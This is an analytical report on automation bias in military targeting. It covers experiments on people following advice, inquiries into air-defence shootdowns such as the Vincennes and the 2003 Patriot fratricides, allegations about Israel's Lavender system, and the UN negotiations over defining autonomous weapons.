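In the first experiment, participants judged the robot's advice to some extent, but so weakly that they would have done much better without it. Since the robot disagreed at random, about 72% of their initial answers should have been right in the trials where it disagreed, too. For accuracy to fall to 53.8% while 58.3% of the answers changed, they must have given up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. By the same calculation, participants in the second experiment gave up 70% of their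 right answers and 62% of their wrong ones. That is hard to reconcile with Holbrook and colleagues' report that participants in both experiments were more inclined to keep an answer that was right.

Time pressure cannot explain these reversals, because participants could take as long as they liked to decide, even though the pictures went by quickly. Uncertainty is a better explanation, since those who changed their answer had been less sure of it at first (49% confident on average in the first experiment, against 66% for those who kept theirs). Participants were also more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they did not treat the choice as only a memory test. However, Holbrook and colleagues designed the task to create doubt and say that it does not resemble how armed forces identify targets.

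Soldiers in training also change their minds about killing when an adviser tells them to. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months in a simulated command post, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then chose, in an imaginary war, among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians. When the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their choice in that direction. The share was almost the same with the robot (49%) as with the human (48%). When the assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their choice again, and about half of the 30 ended up back at their original choice.

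The dilemma has no correct answer, so the cadets' changes of mind are not automation bias in the strict sense. The study also had no group that reconsidered without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers only because someone asked them again. But it does suggest that months of working with a machine did not make these cadets more resistant to its advice than to a colleague's. They had no strict deadline, so the result is also little evidence about the effect of time pressure.

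### People who reject good advice

Kahn and colleagues report that both their groups rejected correct AI advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. They put the rejection rate at 44% of trials for the cadets and 45% for the civilians, but both figures are probably much too high. Each cadet saw five easier pictures, and four of the nine versions of the experiment offered AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 trials with an AI adviser. The calculation for the cadets uses 516 trials, so it must include the many in which the AI agreed with the cadet. About half of the 516, or 258, would have contained correct advice, so 229 refusals would mean that cadets rejected it 89% of the time. In most of those 229 trials, the cadet's first answer was probably already right and there was nothing to change.

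Better evidence of reluctance comes from medicine. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions about their cases and found no improvement on average, although information about the patient's circumstances did help. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent, when both came from the same image. Similarly, if an officer and a targeting program rely on the same drone video, one shadow that looks like a rifle could mislead both, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than two separate sightings.

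Experience can make people either less or more likely to rely too heavily on a machine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study of mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the AI, and a 1998 study of pilots in which the experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission. An expert knows more and can better challenge a suggestion, but may also have stopped looking for what the system fails to report after years in which it hardly ever missed anything.

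Working with a faulty aid can also damage a person's own judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the AI's mistake after they stopped receiving its help. They also carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. If analysts learn from a targeting program in this way, an analyst who has used it for months may repeat its error when checking its suggestions.

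Time pressure does not always make people rely on machines. In 2024 Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues had volunteers solve logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. They found that time pressure changed how people used each kind, and that people who already tended to over-rely on AI used the help differently from those who did not. A practised operator in a hurry may ignore a suggestion because reading it takes time. The crew of the USS Vincennes, under extreme stress, acted against correct information from their own system. The usual claim that pressure makes people follow the machine is plausible where the machine offers the quickest way to an answer, but neither the aircraft surveys nor the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues tested it by changing only the time limit.

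### What volunteers can show about crews

Laboratory results are more useful for comparing arrangements than for estimating rates in the field. If the same kind of person does worse with a wrong recommendation than with wrong information, the difference probably reflects how people handle advice, and there is no obvious reason why it would disappear among military personnel. But the 67% reversal figure from the online experiment by Holbrook and colleagues can't serve as an estimate for an air-defence crew, who have trained on their equipment and know its common faults.

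Motivation and skill make a large difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Three studies of specialists working in their own field found much weaker bias, and all four studies that found no bias also had specialists doing familiar work. (The survey's groups of studies that found bias add up to ten, not nine, so its count is approximate.) These results suggest that many experiments exaggerate automation bias by giving people no reason to check the machine's suggestions.

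Other differences could make a real crew more likely to follow the machine. Volunteers do not have a commander who expects a certain number of targets by evening, or colleagues who have already agreed. They rarely wait through eight quiet hours before an important suggestion. The advice in the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues was also no better than chance, and an armed force is unlikely to buy a system that is wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A crew that has seen hundreds of correct suggestions in a row has good reason to check the next one less carefully.

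People's stated views on military AI are an even poorer guide to their behaviour. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, not all of which were in the aircraft survey. Support fell as the proposed use became more lethal or more automated, and fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Someone can sincerely hold that view and still approve nearly everything a program suggests.

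### A thousand suggestions

Suppose a program suggests 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 5% of both kinds, which removes 45 right suggestions and 5 wrong ones. Of the 950 that remain, 95 are wrong, or 10%, the same share as before the review. A second reviewer rejects 5% of the right suggestions and 80% of the wrong ones. This leaves 855 right and 20 wrong, so about 2.3% of the approved targets are wrong.

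| Reviewer | Right suggestions approved | Wrong suggestions approved | Approval rate | Approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 900 | 100 | 100% | 10% |
| Refuses 5% of both kinds | 855 | 95 | 95% | 10% |
| Refuses half of both kinds | 450 | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| Refuses 5% of the right and 80% of the wrong | 855 | 20 | 87.5% | 2.3% |

In general, if *w* is the share of suggestions that are wrong, and the reviewer refuses a share *b* of the wrong ones and *g* of the right ones, the share of approved targets that are wrong is

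*w*(1 − *b*) / [*w*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *w*)(1 − *g*)]

When *b* equals *g*, this reduces to *w*. The reviewer who refuses half of everything halves the number of wrong attacks, but only by halving all attacks, as tossing a coin would. In the first experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, when the robot contradicted participants, they refused about 47% of its wrong answers and 28% of its right ones. Applied to these 1,000 suggestions, those rates would leave 7.6% of the approved targets wrong and about 250 correct suggestions refused.

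A more accurate program can make up for a less careful reviewer. If only 10 of the 1,000 suggestions are wrong and a complacent reviewer catches 3 of them, 7 wrong targets get through, compared with 20 for the careful reviewer above using the less accurate program. An army could reasonably prefer that result. But the improvement would come from the program, and if the program started to fail because the enemy had changed vehicles or someone had fed it false data, the reviewer would offer little protection.

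An investigator cannot tell from the approval rate alone whether a reviewer is judging a program's suggestions or following them. If the program is wrong once in 100 suggestions, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and so does someone who refuses one in 100 at random. To tell the two apart, the investigator would have to find out which suggestions were wrong, including those that led to an attack, and compare them with the refusals.

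## What happened when crews and analysts had only seconds or minutes?

To compare a person's decision with a machine's output, an investigator needs to know what the screen showed and whether it was right. Air-defence accidents sometimes provide both, because warships and missile batteries may record their data, and nobody disputes that shooting down a friendly jet or an airliner was the wrong decision. The people in these cases had between about ten seconds and a few minutes, so their experience doesn't apply to threats that allow less than a second.

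### The Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing about 290 people. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. His report, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), draws on the ship's data tapes. Technicians used them to reconstruct the aircraft's path and identify which buttons operators had pressed.

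The tapes show an ordinary flight. The ship's radar found the aircraft 47 nautical miles away and tracked it climbing through 2,500 feet at 44 miles, 9,200 feet at 22 miles and nearly 13,000 feet at 10 miles, when the ship fired its first missile. The airliner never descended, stayed inside its air corridor and answered electronic challenges with the type of code that civilian aircraft use.

The crew came to believe the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. About three minutes after take-off, the sailor in charge of identification saw a military code on his display and announced a possible F-14. According to Fogarty, the sailor had selected the airliner as it left the runway, but the zone in which his equipment listened for replies stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds, and a military aircraft on the ground there may have answered. Later, when the airliner was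 about 15 miles away, a petty officer began calling out that it was losing height, though his own console showed it climbing.

Fogarty calculated that the captain, Will Rogers, had three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft to confirm that it was a fighter. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, estimated that Rogers had less than a minute to make the final decision. The first report that the aircraft was descending came 20 to 30 seconds before he decided.

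The time was short, but checking the altitude took only a glance. Rogers' chief adviser on air defence had the correct figure on the console in front of him. He passed on the false report without looking, and told investigators that he'd had no reason to doubt the people who gave it to him. Rogers was in a worse position because the large displays he used could not show altitude, and he had set his to follow the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and he had ordered a full-rudder turn at 30 knots to bring the other to bear. When an officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it.

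Other checks were less useful than they seemed. The crew had a timetable of civilian flights, but flight 655 left 27 minutes late. They also broadcast repeated warnings, but Fogarty thought the pilot probably wasn't listening to that frequency during a busy climb, and that the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, and two of his crew thought it was a flight carrying Muslim pilgrims. It was therefore possible to reach the right judgment in the time available. But the Sides was not in a gunfight, and the airliner's course would not have brought it directly over the ship.

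Fogarty found no negligence. He blamed stress, the crew's fixation on the task and "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit the story they expect. He also wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his combat system. The crew's mistake was therefore close to the opposite of automation bias, since they would have done better to believe the machine's altitude reading. The equipment's design also contributed, because it made altitude hard for the captain to see and let an operator attach one aircraft's reply to another aircraft.

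His superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal and sent the air-defence adviser a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away could attack while climbing too. He recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Crist has the better argument. Rogers had already held his fire once because he lacked confirmation, and Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft meant no harm. Crist, Crowe and Fogarty were all judging the conduct of their own armed forces, and they did not have the airliner's flight recorder.

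The tapes also show how unreliable memory can be after such an event. The supervisor of the ship's air controllers remembered seeing the aircraft at 7,800 feet when the missile struck, but it passed through that height 33 seconds later, as it fell into the sea.

### Patriot crews who believed the computer

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft because people acted on incorrect reports from the system. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot needs the operator's approval to fire, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s US system built to fight a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. He argues that Safeguard's logic was a poor fit for Patriot's crowded lower airspace, where misidentification is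 much more likely.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic challenge, got no reply and fired in self-defence.

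The challenge failed for two reasons. The Tornado's equipment for answering encrypted challenges had a fault that the airmen didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could also have sent a simpler, unencrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with another battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding air traffic. The ministry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off in this way, not that it fired without a person.

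The British inquiry blamed the criteria in Patriot's computer, which covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. It also faulted the rules of engagement, the flight routes and the training, which had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. The two findings are compatible, because those rules gave the crew little reason to question the machine.

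The second loss came in April. After the Tornado, commanders wanted to check again before each shot, so they kept the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. According to Hawley, interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

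The standby arrangement had given the officer a form of approval, but he either did not know or had forgotten that readying the launchers would release a shot. An army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time. He isn't neutral, since he had warned the army in 1992 about relying on the automatic mode, but his account explains how an order to ready the launchers had the effect of an order to fire.

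In its simpler public account, Central Command concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). If all three were responding to the same false track, their agreement was almost no extra evidence that the track was a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating method was "largely automatic" and suited to heavy missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that earlier tests had shown the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but crews' training did not cover this. The army had also put inexperienced people in key posts and drilled them in routines. A second look from someone who knew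 how the system fails could have helped a great deal, but the army had not prepared its crews to take one.

### Flight 752 and ten seconds over Tehran

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an air-defence unit of its Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

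Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the unit had changed position and failed to realign its radar with north. Its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so an aircraft leaving the airport appeared to be coming from somewhere else. The operator tried to contact a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. He fired without the permission his orders required.

The ten-second figure comes from the commander of the force responsible, so it needs independent support. It also can't explain the second missile, which the unit fired roughly half a minute after the first. A misaligned radar gives a wrong bearing but can still measure height and speed correctly, and this target was climbing at the speed of an airliner. In 2021, a Canadian government team found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but it held Iran's authorities responsible for recklessness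 and incompetence. The authorities had left the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected an American attack. Closing it would have protected the aircraft without requiring anyone to recognise it in ten seconds.

### The Gettysburg and its own carrier's jets

The fullest recent findings are about USS Gettysburg, a cruiser protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea in December 2024. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a 152-page navy investigation into how the ship fired missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18s within about a minute. The first missile hit a jet, whose two airmen ejected and survived, and the second missed. Task & Purpose reports that the ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

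The jets were returning to the carrier and appeared on the Gettysburg's screens as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). Investigators found that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that they were friendly. The captain had lost track of what was happening around his ship, and the team in the combat information centre, the room from which a warship's crew directs combat, could not help him regain that awareness. In a statement that Janes quotes, the navy blames too little training with the rest of the carrier group, a lack of cohesion in that group, and a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser, the navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a commander is wrong. Air Force Times also lists failed equipment and rushed training.

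Both the Gettysburg and the Vincennes had signs that the aircraft was not an enemy, but neither crew conveyed them to the captain in a way that changed his mind. Crowe wrote of Rogers, the Vincennes captain, that given what was in his mind, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". But the 2025 investigators found that the Gettysburg captain's decision was neither reasonable nor prudent on the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). The facts may explain part of the difference, since Rogers was in a gunfight and had received a false report from a trusted adviser. But Crowe also started from what Rogers believed, which makes a mistake easier to excuse than asking what a captain should have concluded from his information.

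### Habsora and Lavender

No public inquiry comparable with these has examined Israel's target lists in Gaza. Most of the detail comes from reports that the journalist Yuval Abraham wrote for +972 and Local Call in 2023 and 2024, based mainly on the accounts of unnamed intelligence officers. The reports describe Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", as a system that proposes buildings to attack, and Lavender as one that marks people.

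Official and named sources have described Habsora and its pace. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) said on its website in November 2023 that the system helps produce targets quickly, and that a human analyst compares its recommendations with their own identification. In an interview earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, said the number of targets had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that the military attacked half of the 100.

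The claims about how people reviewed Lavender's suggestions depend on unnamed sources. Abraham's April 2024 report relies on six intelligence officers, who said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. They also said the military checked several hundred of the names by hand, found that about 90% belonged to an armed group, and then approved the list for wide use.

If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been listed by mistake. This figure does not measure wrongful deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list, and many strikes killed people who were not on it. The error rate depends on how the checkers decided who was a member. Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and people who shared a militant's name.

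According to the officers, the 20-second check that a person was male relied on the armed groups having no women in their military ranks. It would catch a woman whom the software had marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a militant from a male police officer or a male neighbour with the same name. If most of the errors were men wrongly marked as militants, the review would barely have lowered the error rate.

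The IDF rejects this account, saying it does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own rules.

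The denial and the allegation could both be partly accurate, because a directive sets out what analysts were supposed to do, while the officers described what they say happened under pressure. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software itself marked people as militants, and the public evidence does not settle that. On the Vincennes, investigators could check testimony against tapes that recorded what each console showed and which buttons people pressed. Similar logs from the targeting offices, showing when an analyst opened a file, what they read and when they approved it, would do more to settle the 20-second claim than further interviews or official statements.

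### Decision support in the wars of 2025 and 2026

American officials have confirmed in general terms that their forces use decision-support software in combat. Schuyler Moore, then the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that image-recognition software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month, and that people checked its results. She said software that suggested the order of attack or the best weapon had done worse than people in an exercise. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who headed the command, said his forces were using several AI tools to sort through large amounts of data in the war with Iran, and that people would always make the final decision about what to shoot.

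Accounts of particular products are often weaker. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that American forces had used Anthropic's language model Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Even if that is correct, it does not establish that anyone approved an attack because Claude suggested it, since a language model can summarise documents or translate intercepted messages without proposing a target.

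Ukraine is more open about its systems. Its defence ministry describes Delta as a shared battlefield map that combines reports from drones, satellites and troops, and says that its Avengers software recognises thousands of Russian vehicles a week in drone video. Ukraine therefore confirms that it uses these systems, but the performance figure is still its own claim. Readers cannot tell from a count of detections how many were correct or what a soldier checked before firing.

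None of these accounts includes how long a person spent on a suggestion, the detail that makes the Lavender allegation so specific. Statements that a human makes the final decision could describe an hour spent examining the evidence or a 20-second check.

### What set the pace

In the air-defence cases, the crews believed they were about to be hit, so waiting seemed dangerous. Given that belief, the time pressure was inherent in the situation. None of the tracks was in fact an attack, and waiting would have done the crews no harm, but they could not know that at the time. A crew that always waits will eventually do so when a real missile is coming. A year before the Vincennes incident, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles that the ship made no attempt to shoot down, and 37 sailors died. Fogarty lists the memory of the Stark among the influences on Rogers.

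Organisations' earlier decisions still determined how much a crew knew when the supposed threat appeared. The Patriot battery had gone to war without its communications equipment, and the Gettysburg had trained too little with the carrier's aircraft and the other ships in its group. With the right codes loaded and a view of the coalition's own flights, the Patriot crew would still have had only a minute, but that might have been enough to identify a Tornado.

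An organisation working from a list of suspected militants has much more control over how long decisions take. A particular strike may have a real deadline because the target can move, but that doesn't explain why analysts should take only 20 seconds to check whether the person belongs on the list. They can do that check before anyone locates the person or sends an aircraft. If the allegation is true, the organisation created most of the time pressure itself.

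### The engagements nobody investigates

Inquiries usually follow failures, so a history based on them is mostly about failures. The navy had no downed friendly aircraft to investigate when the USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile seconds before impact. Boards also don't convene when a captain correctly holds fire, and the judgement of the Sides' captain is on record only because another ship's crew got it wrong.

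In 2003, Patriot rarely shot down friendly aircraft, but these mistakes made up a high share of its engagements because there were so few real targets. The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot engaged all nine, with eight clear successes and one probable one. Hawley adds the two friendly aircraft, which gives 11 engagements, 18% of them against friends. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in every 20,500 flights. If Iraq had fired 900 such missiles and everything else, including the crews' habits, had stayed the same, two of 902 engagements would have been against friends, or about 0.2%.

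Trusting the machine was therefore right nine times out of 11. If an army had responded to the two losses by refusing every shot it could not confirm, it might have let some of the nine missiles through. But the successes are not evidence of careful human judgement, because a crew that approved everything, or an unwatched system in automatic mode, would have fired at the same missiles.

Faults can also go unnoticed when a system seems to have succeeded. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports from the 1991 Gulf War that Patriot's automatic mode had come close to shooting down friendly aircraft. No one died in these near misses, and the army came home confident in the system, then cut its crews' training and experience. If a board had examined the near misses, it might have found the identification problems 12 years before the Tornado was shot down.

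The record is probably even less complete for target lists. When a missile battery hits a friendly jet, the air force notices within minutes that an aircraft is missing. But if a civilian dies because software marked him as a militant, the military may continue to count him as one. The mistaken approval looks the same as a correct one unless someone outside the targeting office re-examines the file.

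## Is a weapon still autonomous if a person must press the button?

Under the main definitions in use, a weapon that cannot fire until a person approves the shot is not autonomous, however little thought the person gives it. The definitions differ when the person can only veto a shot, approves several targets at once, or uses a weapon with more than one mode. The label determines whether senior US officials must review a weapon before the armed forces develop it, and it would determine which weapons a future agreement from the Geneva talks covers.

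### American policy and the Red Cross

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The Directive calls a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". Sari still used the 2023 wording in August 2026. Such a weapon is still autonomous if an operator can override it. If the operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, the Directive calls it an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon.

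A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. The machine may still find and identify possible targets, highlight them on the operator's screen, time the shot and steer the missile. Software may therefore pick one vehicle out of a thousand and present it for approval, and the weapon remains semi-autonomous because, formally, the operator selected the target.

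The first definition depends on what a weapon can do, and the second on what its makers and users intend. A homing missile that looks for its target after launch may satisfy both. The operator intends it to hit a particular ship, but it can hit another if its seeker finds that one first. The Directive classes such missiles as semi-autonomous if forces use them in ways that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. This works well enough against a warship on the open sea, but a missile's category then depends on tactics as well as design.

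The Directive normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, but only if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or massed attacks are also exempt, provided they target objects and not people. This second exemption covers the Phalanx gun, which may have to fire too quickly for a sailor to approve each burst. The gun still counts as autonomous in its automatic mode, but it does not need this approval.

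The ICRC's shorter definition, which Sari also quotes, covers weapons that select and engage one or more targets "without human intervention". In a 2021 position, the ICRC explained that the user of such a weapon does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. This explanation puts more weight on what the user knew. An officer who approves a single proposed target knows what the weapon will hit, so the result is the same as under the Directive. Neither definition sets a minimum for what counts as intervention.

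### The dispute over "identify" and "select"

The Group of Governmental Experts is the United Nations body in Geneva that has negotiated text on lethal autonomous weapons. It works by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. Its chair from 2024 to 2026, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising a single draft called the rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists versions from November 2024 and from March, May and September 2025. The Group calls its definition a "working characterization" so that states can agree on what they are discussing without committing to a legal definition.

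For two years the Group argued over whether the definition should cover weapons that "identify, select and engage" targets or just "select and engage" them. It dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December (Sari, *Target Selection by Machines*, Lieber Institute, 2026). In September 2025, delegations spent part of a week on the definition and ended by discussing new wording from the ICRC (Varella, *Make It or Break It*, 2025).

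Adding a third verb with "and" can only narrow the definition, because the machine then has to do one more thing by itself. Suppose software labels every boat in a strait as hostile or harmless, and a sailor clicks to confirm each label. The software then decides which of the hostile boats to shoot at, and fires. This weapon is autonomous if the definition is "select and engage", but if it is "identify, select and engage", the weapon's owner could argue that it isn't, because the sailor's click was human intervention in the identification.

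Sari mentions a similar concern, that a nominal human contribution to one function could keep a weapon from meeting the definition, but he does not attribute it to any state. Bangladesh and Cameroon came close to raising it in the Group's debate on 31 August 2026, though neither asked the Group to treat a careless approval as no approval. Bangladesh said that human control should extend to determining the specific targets. Cameroon said that human design and programming were not enough to establish meaningful human control when a system uses force.

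Sari would return to "select and engage" and read selection as including identification. He argues that neither task belongs wholly to the person or the machine, even in an autonomous weapon. People choose the category of target, write the target profile and set how close a match has to be, and the machine then finds a particular object that fits. In NATO's targeting process, staff select targets over a long process of finding candidates, checking the intelligence, confirming that each is a lawful target and ranking them. Sari therefore thinks it more useful to establish which of these tasks people completed before activation than to argue about which verbs to use.

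His reading would deal with the sailor who only confirms labels. It would not change the ordinary case, in which a person approves each shot, because a weapon that waits for approval does not engage without intervention, no matter what the definition requires for identifying and selecting targets.

It is still doubtful whether someone who approves a suggestion has selected anything. Sari points out that in ordinary usage, selecting means preferring some alternatives over others. An officer who looks at ten vehicles and picks one has done that. If the software picks one of the ten and shows the officer only that one, an officer who says yes has authorised the software's selection. The Directive treats both cases as selection by the operator.

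### From the December draft to the September agreement

The 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defined the weapons it covered as systems that can identify, select and engage targets with no human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". A weapon still met this definition if a person set the parameters of its targets. By 5 June 2026, the wording had become "without intervention by a human operating the system", and the draft excluded systems if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determined the specific target or group of targets.

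Israel's Harpy is an example of what the definition is meant to cover. It circles over an area, searches for radar signals that match a stored library and dives on the source. Its operators choose the type of target but need not know where any radar is, because the weapon selects the individual radar. The definition excludes a missile aimed at a particular bridge and, on its face, a strike that software proposed and an officer approved.

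The exclusion took up much of the debate when the Group began its last session on 31 August. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, gives the main positions. Panama and Bangladesh wanted the exclusion to apply to a "group of specific targets", so that people would have to determine every member of the group. In den Bosch preferred "specific group of targets", because the other version would make the word "group" redundant. Mexico proposed deleting the reference to groups.

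Ireland saw a loophole in the exclusion as a whole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates. A formation of vehicles moving at 20 kilometres an hour is 10 kilometres away after half an hour, and other vehicles may have joined it. To meet this concern, in den Bosch proposed that personnel also be required to determine the moment of engagement. The United Kingdom and Singapore objected that nobody can do that for many existing weapons, such as mines, torpedoes and loitering munitions (which wait in the air for a target). The United Kingdom suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead.

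China wanted the definition to cover only systems designed primarily to kill people. In den Bosch refused, citing the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which armies later found was also an excellent anti-tank weapon. But he added "with lethal force" to the draft. Israel welcomed the phrase, according to another United Nations transcript. Panama, Cuba and Austria had objected that it clashed with a later clause, which keeps a weapon within the definition even when a particular use only injures people or damages objects.

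The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Hours earlier, in den Bosch had read out the understandings behind the definition, which are recorded in a United Nations transcript. The words "is capable of" apply to everything after them, so the designer's purpose and the weapon's primary function do not matter. A "specific group of targets" means one that the people responsible for the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they have determined only a category and the system decides which objects in it to engage, the weapon still meets the definition.

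The definition's emphasis on capability prevents a state from excluding a weapon by saying that it was built for something else. But it is hard to apply to weapons with an approval button, because the approval requirement may be only a software setting. A drone that could attack without approval if someone changed the setting is arguably already capable of doing so. If this latent capability counts, the definition covers many weapons that their owners call semi-autonomous. If it doesn't, a state could build a weapon that falls outside the definition and turn off the approval requirement when a war starts.

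A reasonable dividing line would be whether the crew can make the change in the field. A switch on the console would count as part of the weapon's capability, while new software from the manufacturer would make the weapon a modified one that needs a new review. The Group did not settle when modifications require review, and the United States and France both listed the question as unresolved the following week.

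### Two more years

Some 128 countries accepted the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but they disagreed about its purpose. In the hours before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the definition was descriptive and that the text created no new legal obligations. It also said that references to control did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that the Group's work should not lead to a binding treaty.

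The countries restated their positions at a preparatory meeting a week later, which the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records:

- Russia said that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new bans or restrictions. It wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion and each state to decide how to exercise human control.
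- The United States praised the agreed definition and asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It did not call for a treaty.
- Austria and South Africa wanted the Review Conference to start negotiations. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions and changes to the text.

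Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's text, including 66 parties to the convention.

The ICRC also wanted negotiations. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) calls the draft a sufficient basis for them and urges states not to narrow the definition. It also proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. This limit is meant to exclude objects such as a civilian bus, which may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but could be back in civilian service by the time the weapon strikes.

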